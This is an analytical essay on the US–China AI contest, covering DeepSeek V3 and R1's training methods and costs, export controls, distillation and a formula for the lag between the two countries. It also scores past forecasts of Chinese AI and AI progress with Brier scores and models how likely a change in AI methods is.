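**Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The choice works as follows in V3:

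1. The model represents the token as a list of numbers, *u*, and each expert *i* has its own learned list, *e*ᵢ.
2. A router multiplies the two lists together and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, sᵢ = σ(*u* · *e*ᵢ).
3. The router keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight, which gives weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer adds the weighted outputs of those eight experts to the output of one expert that every token uses.

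V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token. V2 has 236 billion and uses 21 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reported that training on one token takes 250 billion operations for V3 and 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many, for Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters.

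The main difficulty is that a router tends to favour a few experts, so the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training goal, which made the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert a small adjustment that affects only whether the router picks it. After each training step, they lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for idle ones.

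Chinese developers were already building mixture-of-experts models in 2021 and 2022. Ding and Xiao's survey lists several, including one by Alibaba with a trillion parameters, which they described as scaling up "while limiting compute costs". The design was a clue that developers in China were learning to use fewer chips, although commentators had good reason to dismiss the huge parameter counts as hype.

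To write each new token, a language model uses attention to draw on all the earlier ones. It stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, so that it does not have to recalculate them. In a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. V3 compresses each token's key and value into one short list, stores that with a small record of the token's position, and rebuilds the full lists when needed. The model learns how to compress and rebuild them during training.

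Zhao and colleagues put the memory at about 70 kilobytes per token for V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 128,000 tokens, roughly the longest V3 can handle, that comes to about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. Using less memory mostly makes the model cheaper to run, which helps explain DeepSeek's low prices, but does little to reduce the cost of training.

**Low-precision training.** Developers usually store the numbers in a model with 16 bits each. DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8 bits, which halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed but risks larger rounding errors. The engineers found that the H800 could be wrong by almost 2% when it added up long sums of 8-bit products, and that one unusually large number could make every number that shared its scale less accurate. They therefore scaled numbers in small groups of 128, moved partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic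 at regular intervals, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the resulting loss of accuracy in trials on smaller models below 0.25%.

DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slow links. Experts on different machines must exchange data constantly, and without changes V3 would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. The engineers had the chips calculate one batch while exchanging data for another, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

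### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from a version of V3 that had not gone through its final training. It first tried reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero, a name that recalls AlphaZero, which learned without human examples. R1-Zero, however, had first been trained on an enormous amount of human text. During reinforcement learning, a program compared each result with the known answer or ran the code, so nobody had to write out worked solutions. Training favoured answers that scored above the average of the model's answers to the same problem.

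R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages, mostly English and Chinese. For R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describe, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. It trained V3 on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with simple rules that rewarded correct answers, the right format and a consistent language.
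3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, mixed them with ordinary tasks to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time on all kinds of requests, with a second neural network judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

This saved labour, since a checking program costs almost nothing compared with experts who write out solutions.

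### What the $5.6 million covers

Many journalists compared V3's published training cost with the billions that American companies spend. DeepSeek's figure has a much narrower meaning.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
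| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's total is an estimate of the cost of renting 2,048 chips for one successful run of about 57 days. The company disclosed that it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and R1's training.

The pretraining hours for V3 are at least plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens would require 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in those hours, each chip would have performed about 390 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifth of the H800's theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic. This does not prove the total, because outsiders can count V3's parameters but not the tokens used to train it.

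The costs left out of the published figure are much larger than the figure itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. At DeepSeek's own price of $2 an hour per chip, renting that many for a year would cost $876 million, about 157 times the figure for V3. The reports may be wrong, and the chips served other purposes too. Even so, the cost of the whole laboratory is a better guide than the cost of one training run to whether a small company could repeat DeepSeek's success.

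### Turning a compute advantage into a lag

The chip forecasts and the 2023 estimates can be connected with a simple formula. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability each calculation yields. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the follower has grown by *g*ᵗ, and it reaches the leader's present position when *g*ᵗ = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

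lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*.

If, purely for illustration, the leader has ten times as much compute and the follower's chips provide 2.5 times as much calculation each year as the year before, the lag is ln 10 / ln 2.5, or 2.5 years, which is within the range Toner and colleagues reported. If better methods also triple the follower's efficiency each year, *g* rises to 7.5 and the lag falls to 1.1 years, although the American advantage in chips is unchanged.

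With *g* at 7.5, a lag of two to three years would require an American advantage of 56 to 420 times, far more than anyone has claimed. The 2023 estimate therefore makes sense only if better methods hardly helped China. That is hard to reconcile with "coasting in the slipstream", since riders in a slipstream benefit from the work of those in front.

Current estimates of the inputs differ widely. Foreign Affairs published an estimate that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, a ratio of 7. Epoch AI's figures for clusters in May 2025 give a ratio of 5. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed in January 2025 that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of a major American company's. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter was growing by a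 factor of about 2.5 a year. Amodei cited his team's 2020 estimate that efficiency was improving by a factor of 1.68 a year and guessed that the figure had since risen to about 4.

| Leader's advantage (*R*) | Lag if efficiency grows 1.68 times a year (*g* = 4.2) | Lag if efficiency grows 4 times a year (*g* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 7, from Foreign Affairs | 16 months | 10 months |
| 5, from Epoch AI | 13 months | 8 months |
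| 2.5, from Amodei's range | 8 months | 5 months |

The measured averages of seven and eight months fall within this table, but this only weakly supports the formula, because several different combinations give the same answer. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for China, because Amodei's 4 includes some hardware improvement that is already counted in the growth in chip sales, and because China's chip supply has probably grown more slowly than the world's. The company-level ratio is also probably more relevant than the national one, because American compute is divided among several competitors and much of it is used to answer customers' requests instead of training new models.

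The formula also implies that a successful freeze would have lengthened the lag every year. Suppose China's stock of chips had stopped growing in October 2022 while America's multiplied by 2.5 each year, and both countries' methods had become three times as efficient each year. *R* would have multiplied by 2.5 annually, and the lag would have grown by ln 2.5 / ln 3 years, or about ten months, each year. By October 2026 it would have grown by more than three years. The measured lag did not grow that fast, so either China's supply did not freeze or its developers found other ways to catch up.

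### A break in the trend or the expected fall in cost

Amodei published his essay a week after R1 appeared, and after Nvidia's share price had fallen about 17%. He argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He wrote that developers constantly find ways to get the same ability with less compute, and use the savings to train stronger models.

Amodei used rough numbers. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". Costs were falling about four times a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute, which he called generous to DeepSeek. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it was eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet.

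Whether V3 beat that trend depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which he did not give. V3 cost $5.6 million, so it would have matched the trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million, eight times as much. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted, but without the twofold allowance for quality, the trend would have predicted about $7.5 million, and V3 cost less than that. The conclusion therefore depends on a competitor's guesses about quality and the rate of progress. A reply on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objected that he had dated Sonnet by its first version while praising the coding skills of a later one, which made V3 look further behind than it was. DeepSeek's own report did acknowledge that V3 was slightly worse than Sonnet at software engineering.

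Amodei was probably right that V3 did not break the trend. It was within a factor of two of the trend, and DeepSeek built it from the transformer, pretraining and other known parts. He agreed that something had changed, because a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected reduction in cost.

Amodei's account of R1 is more open to question. He called it much less interesting than V3 because it essentially repeated OpenAI's work on o1. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI test of abstract reasoning considered more important than R1. R1-Zero showed publicly that a strong model could learn to reason from automatic checks alone. OpenAI may already have known this, but its competitors did not. OpenAI began the shift to reasoning models, which changed the dominant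 way of building AI, and DeepSeek published its method so that anyone with a good starting model could use it.

Amodei also thought that this was a temporary "crossover point". He argued that reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could build good reasoning models until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions. He expected this period to end "rapidly". That forecast is *not borne out*, because almost two years later more companies make strong reasoning models than in January 2025, and several of them are Chinese.

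### Did the export controls fail?

Critics said V3 proved that the controls had failed, or even that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to innovate. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. According to the reports he cited, its 50,000 chips included H800s, which the first rules allowed, H20s, which were still legal, and H100s, which someone must have smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules. Amodei took this mixture as evidence that the controls were working, since a company free to choose would have bought only H100s.

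Amodei was right that V3 is a poor test of the later, stricter rules, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first version had allowed. He was less convincing when he wrote that the controls were never meant to stop China getting "a few tens of thousands of chips". The legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls* describes the aim of the 2022 rules as preventing China from using, making or developing high-end chips. A January 2023 commentary, republished as CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), described them as designed to "freeze" Chinese advanced chip production and supercomputing. Allen had written of "strangling with an intent to kill". By those standards the controls fell well short. Amodei had replaced the original aim with the more modest one of keeping China from getting the millions of chips that he thought the most advanced AI would need in 2026 or 2027.

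His claim that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations is partly right. Mixture of experts and compressed memory save money on any chip, and American companies had good reason to want them too. But some of DeepSeek's work on communication between chips was a direct response to the H800's slow links. Zhao and colleagues list limited bandwidth among the constraints that shaped V3's design. The controls therefore probably had more effect on how DeepSeek cut costs than on whether it tried to.

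The controls still limit work that needs large numbers of chips. A company with enough chips for one good training run may not have enough to run many experiments at once or to serve hundreds of millions of users. The 7 to 1 ratio in compute is the strongest evidence for this, although American companies' greater spending would have produced some of that gap without any controls.

Amodei forecast that the world of 2026 and 2027 would be either "unipolar", with only America and its allies having the most powerful AI, or "bipolar", with China having it too, depending on whether China obtained millions of chips. The deadline has not passed, so the forecast is *still open*. So far China has far less compute than America, but its models are only months behind, which fits neither description well.

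### How much distillation explains

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is another possible reason why a shortage of chips has delayed China so little. It gives a follower examples of good work without the compute needed to discover how to produce them. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the outputs of its R1 series. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products.

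In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans that July. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Both views suit the people who hold them, since the first implies that the chip controls have not failed and the second that Chinese engineers deserve the credit.

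V3 was cheap to train per token because of mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek described in detail and other developers can test. Distillation cannot explain those savings, and it does not fully explain R1 either. OpenAI's o1 showed users its final answers but hid the reasoning behind them, so a competitor could not simply collect that reasoning and train on it. Amodei took no position on the reports of distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training.

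The lag formula gives a rough limit on how much distillation could contribute. With a ratio of 7 and the slower growth in efficiency, the formula predicts a lag of 16 months from compute alone, while evaluators have measured seven or eight. Distillation could explain at most the remaining eight or nine months, and published research and smuggled chips would explain part of that. With the faster growth in efficiency, the predicted lag is ten months, which leaves only two or three to explain. Distillation can therefore be the main reason for the narrow gap only if better methods have helped China relatively little.

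The formula leaves out the delay that distillation involves. A developer can copy a model only after it is available, and then needs time to collect answers and train, so a follower that relied heavily on distillation would stay some months behind however many chips it had. It would also be vulnerable if American companies withheld their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the Chinese lag grows sharply while American companies hold back such models, that will be good evidence for the American official's view.

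## Forecasts stated as probabilities

Most of the forecasters discussed so far used phrases such as "very likely" or "a reasonable chance", which readers can interpret differently. A smaller group gave probabilities, which anyone can score once the outcome is clear. Before 2024, crowds on public forecasting platforms were accurate about Chinese chips and research papers, but hardly anyone asked them how good Chinese models would become. Both specialists and forecasters with excellent records gave low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred.

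### The Brier score

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, describe forecasting as three steps. Someone writes a question with clear rules for deciding the answer, forecasters give numbers, and someone checks which numbers were closest. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.1 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, which LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) uses as its "no-information benchmark". Some platforms add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles these numbers.

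Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose ten events each have a one-in-ten chance and exactly one happens. Someone who said 10% every time averages (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, while someone who said 0% averages 0.10 and someone who said 30% averages 0.13. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

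A single result also proves little, because it takes a record of many questions to tell skill from luck. In the example, the forecaster who said 10% was right about all ten events, including the one that happened.

The best-known record comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers, who won easily and beat the agency's own analysts. They called the best 2% superforecasters. According to Dardaman and Gupta, superforecasters differed from the rest less in expertise than in their habit of treating beliefs as hypotheses and changing them when the facts changed.

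### Questions about China before 2024

CSET started a crowd forecasting site called Foretell in 2020. It later became INFER, at the University of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The site has closed, but its archive has 298 scored questions. Metaculus, a public site that combines its users' forecasts, has a series of 45 questions on *AI in China*. Good Judgment Open, the public site of a company that grew out of Tetlock's work, seems to have had no questions about Chinese AI before 2024.

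Each of the eight questions below has a clear result. Where forecasters chose among several answers, the table treats the correct answer as a yes-or-no question.

| Question | Platform | Crowd's last forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US puts the chipmaker SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, by 14 October 2020 | Foretell | 18% | no | 0.03 |
| No other leading Chinese chipmaker comes under new US controls in 2021 | Foretell | 64% | yes | 0.13 |
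| US has more AI papers in the top 1% than China in 2021 | Foretell | 73% | yes | 0.07 |
| China's main lithography company lists a new machine in 2022 | INFER | 3% | no | 0.001 |
| China makes 300 to 400 billion chips in 2022 | INFER | 91% | yes | 0.01 |
| A Chinese institution publishes the most high-impact AI research in 2022 | INFER | 73% | yes | 0.07 |
| The EU comes second in high-impact AI articles in 2022 | INFER | 76% | yes | 0.06 |
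| China has a "frontier AI lab" before 2026 | Metaculus | 83% | yes | 0.03 |

The average score of about 0.05 is very good, but the crowds had an easy task. The RAND archive gives the last forecast before each question closed, and some questions closed just before the deadline. The 73% for Chinese research in 2022, for example, dates from the end of that year. Several questions also concerned quantities that change slowly.

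In 2021 China had 0.92 top-1% papers for every American one, counting joint papers for both countries, as Cady and Etzioni did. America was therefore still slightly ahead, so their forecast that China would pass it by 2025 looks better than CSET's earlier count suggested. That count left out joint papers and showed China passing America in 2018.

Only the Metaculus question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was about Chinese models, and its threshold was apparently low. It opened in May 2023 and resolved on 28 May 2024. Another Metaculus question, on when a Chinese laboratory would train a model with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, resolved the same day, presumably because the same model settled both. The median prediction from its 14 forecasters was 3 July 2024, five weeks after the question resolved.

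In June 2023, the month Toner and colleagues reported that China lagged by two or three years, Metaculus asked how many months after a Western developer a Chinese one would train a model with 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's compute. The median forecast settled at 11.6 months, with half the probability between 6.6 and 16.1. That is much closer to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI later measured in models' abilities, but the Metaculus question was about training compute. It therefore could not capture the progress of DeepSeek V3, which matched GPT-4o on many tests after training with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-seventh of the threshold.

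In May 2022, under the heading "Who is winning the AI race", the forecasting platform INFER divided the question into research, human capital and technology, using OECD measures. Its first three questions concerned patents, demand for AI skills and Chinese publications. The forecasters answered well, but INFER had not asked them about language models, although GPT-3 had been out for two years. ChatGPT was released six months later.

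### DeepSeek and the Arena question

In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters how likely a Chinese language model was to rank among the top three on Arena within 12 months. The 88 participants' collective forecast was 30% when DeepSeek's R1 took third place on 23 January 2025. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better).

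The crowd's 30% forecast was a better warning than most of what analysts were writing at the time. In November 2024 Stanford HAI called China "a distant second" in AI. A company or ministry that believed the crowd would have planned for a strong Chinese model as a real possibility within a year, although few would have planned for one within four months.

The result also depended on the words "top three". According to the State of AI Report, a yearly review by investors, Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena by mid-2026 but not first place. If RAND had asked about first place, the answer would have been no, and the same crowd, with the same view of Chinese laboratories, would have scored well instead of badly.

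### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on two tests of language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected about 13%, and Google's Minerva model reached 50%.

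The following year the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock leads, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another. The institute reviewed the first 38 answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of them concerned AI progress, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

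| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists were also wrong, but less badly. On the olympiad, their Brier score was 0.84, against 0.95 for the superforecasters. The scores are close even though the specialists had thought the event almost four times as likely. Brier scores differ little between probabilities near 0 or near 100%, so some researchers prefer a score based on the logarithm of the probability.

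The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters may have expected moderate progress in every field, and so underestimated AI and overestimated carbon capture.

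Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well.

#### Whether a change of method made errors larger

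Forecasts seem to have missed by more where methods changed, though the evidence is thin. The tournament's biggest miss was on the olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level through reasoning models, which did not exist in 2022. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasts were 11 points too low on MMLU, where developers had mostly scaled up training on ordinary text. They were about 37 points too low on MATH, where Google had also trained its model further on mathematical writing and had it write out its working.

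But the superforecasters also assigned a probability of only 7.2% to the result on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on that test in March 2023 by scaling up a known method, well before reasoning models appeared. Forecasters therefore underestimated progress even where the method stayed much the same.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for the tournament. Forecasters underestimated progress on tests of AI but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of papers. One compute measure was the Top500 list of supercomputers, which also distorted the composite indices. Prieto saw no common cause behind the largest misses.

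The forecasters only narrowly beat chance, with an average log score of 0.7, where 0 is the score for spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Prize money did not improve accuracy, and accuracy was no worse on questions about two years away than on those under a year away.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on two hard tests, one of research engineering and one of mathematics, and fairly close on software repair and computer use. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, partly because some forecasters reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. The improvement could be because forecasters already knew about reasoning models, or because they had to look only about a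 year ahead.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the second round, held in August and September 2025. Only 120 of the experts were computer scientists or worked in the industry, and the others were economists and think-tank staff.

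In that round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

The same belief can score well or very badly depending on the date in the question. A 60% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.16, which looks respectable, and the score would be the same if the proof had come in 2039. If the institute had instead asked about a proof by the end of November 2026, and the median expert thought the proof equally likely to come at any time until 2040, the chance of one within about 14 months would be roughly 7%, and the score would be 0.86.

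The panel's median forecasts have stayed low, including on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hardest problems by 2030. That spread is useful because the institute can later check who was right and see what else they believe. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first round, so readers can see how far experts' forecasts moved after a year of rapid progress.

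### Technology forecasts over decades

Longer records of technology forecasts give some support to using trend lines. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of past forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert judgment was better for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too early as too late.

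Kott and Perconti's experts, by contrast, gave good ratings to military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. The two results are compatible, because a long-range forecast can be right about what people will eventually build but wrong about the date by a decade. Assessments of AI leadership need to predict both the date and who will be first, and neither study tested forecasts of that kind.

Extending a trend also works only for the quantity on the graph, as Cady and Etzioni's accurate lines for papers showed.

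### Forecasts of the contest since 2025

At a meeting of Chinese AI developers in Beijing in January 2026, someone asked Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Lin answered "Below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic, as Liu reported in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, a CNN analysis.

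Lin's reason was that American companies were putting huge amounts of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies were "relatively stretched thin". Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same meeting that the gap "may be widening". Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought that China could copy and improve on Western methods very quickly, but he questioned whether it could "actually lead the creation of new paradigms".

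Chinese developers' pessimism about their own chances is somewhat credible, because they might be expected to exaggerate those chances. But they also need more chips and money, so an executive who says his company is short of both may be asking for more as well as making a forecast.

Lin's forecast remains open until January 2031, two months before the deadline for the NSCAI's claim that China could overtake America. The two concern nearly the same event, but only Lin's gives a probability. His forecast will score at least 0.64 if a Chinese company takes the lead and no more than 0.04 if none does, whereas the NSCAI's "could" is consistent with either result. Lin did not specify a measure, however, so a dispute over which ranking shows that a company has overtaken its rivals would make his forecast as hard to score as the NSCAI's.

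Other recent forecasters have used words instead of numerical probabilities. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the security company Recorded Future, judged China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030 and put Chinese models three to six months behind. American intelligence agencies officially use "unlikely" to mean a 20 to 45% chance, which would make this forecast more favourable to China than Lin's. "Sustainably" is also unclear, since nobody has said how long a lead must last. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's web design tests in July 2026, so whether the prediction came true depends on whether that leaderboard counts as "major".

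### How much depends on the question

Forecasts about Chinese chipmaking machines show most clearly how a probability can mislead. INFER's forecasters gave a 3% chance that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment would list a new lithography machine on its website in 2022, and it listed none. But a company under threat of sanctions has good reason not to advertise, so the missing listing is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers had built. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* criticises existing forecasts on the subject for similar reasons. It calls the RAND and Metaculus numbers useful but sensitive to wording, and objects to an industry analyst's prediction of "pre-commercial" Chinese machines by 2030 because the term is imprecise.

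Survey reports can also present other estimates as probabilities. In one part of the expert panel, people read several scenarios for AI and estimated what share of the panel would choose each one. The institute then reported those shares as probabilities. A critic replying to *Introducing LEAP* objected that someone 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, and so would someone far less sure. The critic is right, because the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is not the chance that it will come true.

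Another problem is that few people made some of these forecasts. Eight people answered a question by DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023) about how many wafers SMIC would ship in 2024, and 14 forecast the Chinese lag in training compute. Prieto found that extra forecasters made no difference to accuracy, but his questions had 25 to 100 people each.

Language models may soon remove the shortage of forecasters. GPT-4 did worse than a human crowd in the 2023 test that LSE described, but Lu (2025) found that the best models had better Brier scores than the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions, though they still trailed expert forecasters. If such forecasts become easy to produce, an analyst could collect probabilities on hundreds of indicators of AI leadership at once, including measures that currently seem unimportant. This would have helped INFER in May 2022 if the indicators had included language models.

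## How to forecast when the method itself may change

The American commissioners of 2021 wrote that China could overtake the United States "if current trends do not change". This claim did not account for a change in AI methods, so more forecasters and more questions would not have been enough. A forecaster can instead estimate how likely such a change is, say who would gain from it, and decide in advance which events would show that it had begun. Intelligence analysts and technology forecasters have techniques for each of these steps, but few people have tested whether the techniques make forecasts more accurate.

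### How likely is a decade without a change?

Let *h* be the chance that a new dominant way of building AI arrives in any one year, and assume that it is the same every year. The chance that none arrives in *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

If *h*, the annual chance of a change in method, is 0.2, the chance of ten years without a change is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If "current trends" include the method of building AI, that was also roughly the chance that the commissioners' condition would hold for a decade.

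A full forecast needs a probability for each case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China has a 60% chance of overtaking within ten years if the method stays the same and a 35% chance if it changes. The second figure is lower because American companies were first with both GPT-3 and o1. The combined forecast is

0.107 × 60% + 0.893 × 35% ≈ 38%.

Publishing only the 60% would present the less likely case as the whole forecast. A forecaster who thought that new methods help challengers would set the second figure above 60%, which would also put the combined forecast above 60%.

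| *h* | Average wait for a change | No change in ten years | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 60% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 35% | 44% |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 11% | 38% |
| 0.30 | 3.3 years | 3% | 36% |
| 0.40 | 2.5 years | 0.6% | 35% |

Once *h* reaches about 0.2, its exact value has little effect on the combined forecast. Doubling it to 0.4 lowers the forecast by less than three percentage points, while raising the 35% to 50% adds 13. Analysts who expect frequent changes should therefore spend most of their time estimating which country a change would help, rather than when it will come.

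The model is crude because it treats two or more changes in the decade the same as one, and with *h* at 0.2 the chance of two or more is about 62%. It also counts a change in the last month of the decade, which would come too late to affect the result.

### Estimating *h* from past changes

Dividing the number of past changes in method by the number of years gives an estimate of *h*, but the estimate depends on what counts as a change. For forecasts of leadership, the useful definition is a change that makes different resources scarce. Three recent changes fit this definition: deep learning in 2012, very large language models in 2020 and reasoning models in 2024.

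*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) identified 125 named network designs that appeared between 2012 and 2024. The number of new designs peaked in 2017, the year of the transformer, and again in 2021, when developers were building models that link pictures to text or generate images. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a new era only when a new design displaces the dominant one, as transformers displaced recurrent networks in 2017. Possible successors, such as the state-space model Mamba, have not yet displaced transformers.

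| What counts as a change | Count | *h* | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift in the scarce resources | 2 in 2017–2026 | 0.20 | 38% |
| shift in the scarce resources | 3 in 2007–2026 | 0.15 | 40% |
| shift in the scarce resources | 3 in 1991–2026 | 0.08 | 45% |
| peak in new named designs | 2 in 2012–2024 | 0.15 | 40% |
| new design displaces the dominant one | 1 in 2013–2026 | 0.07 | 47% |

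Reasoning models would not count as a change under either of the last two definitions, because developers built them by applying a new kind of training to an existing design. The new training still altered what a developer needed, so a count of designs is a poor guide to *h* here.

Three events are also very little data. The exact 95% interval for three changes in 20 years puts *h* between 3% and 38%. Across that range, the chance of a decade without a change falls from 72% to less than 1%, and the combined forecast falls from 53% to 35%. The interval also assumes a constant rate, but the gaps between changes have shrunk from about 22 years to eight and then four, if the count starts with the turn to neural networks around 1990. Change may be speeding up, or people may remember recent changes better than old ones.

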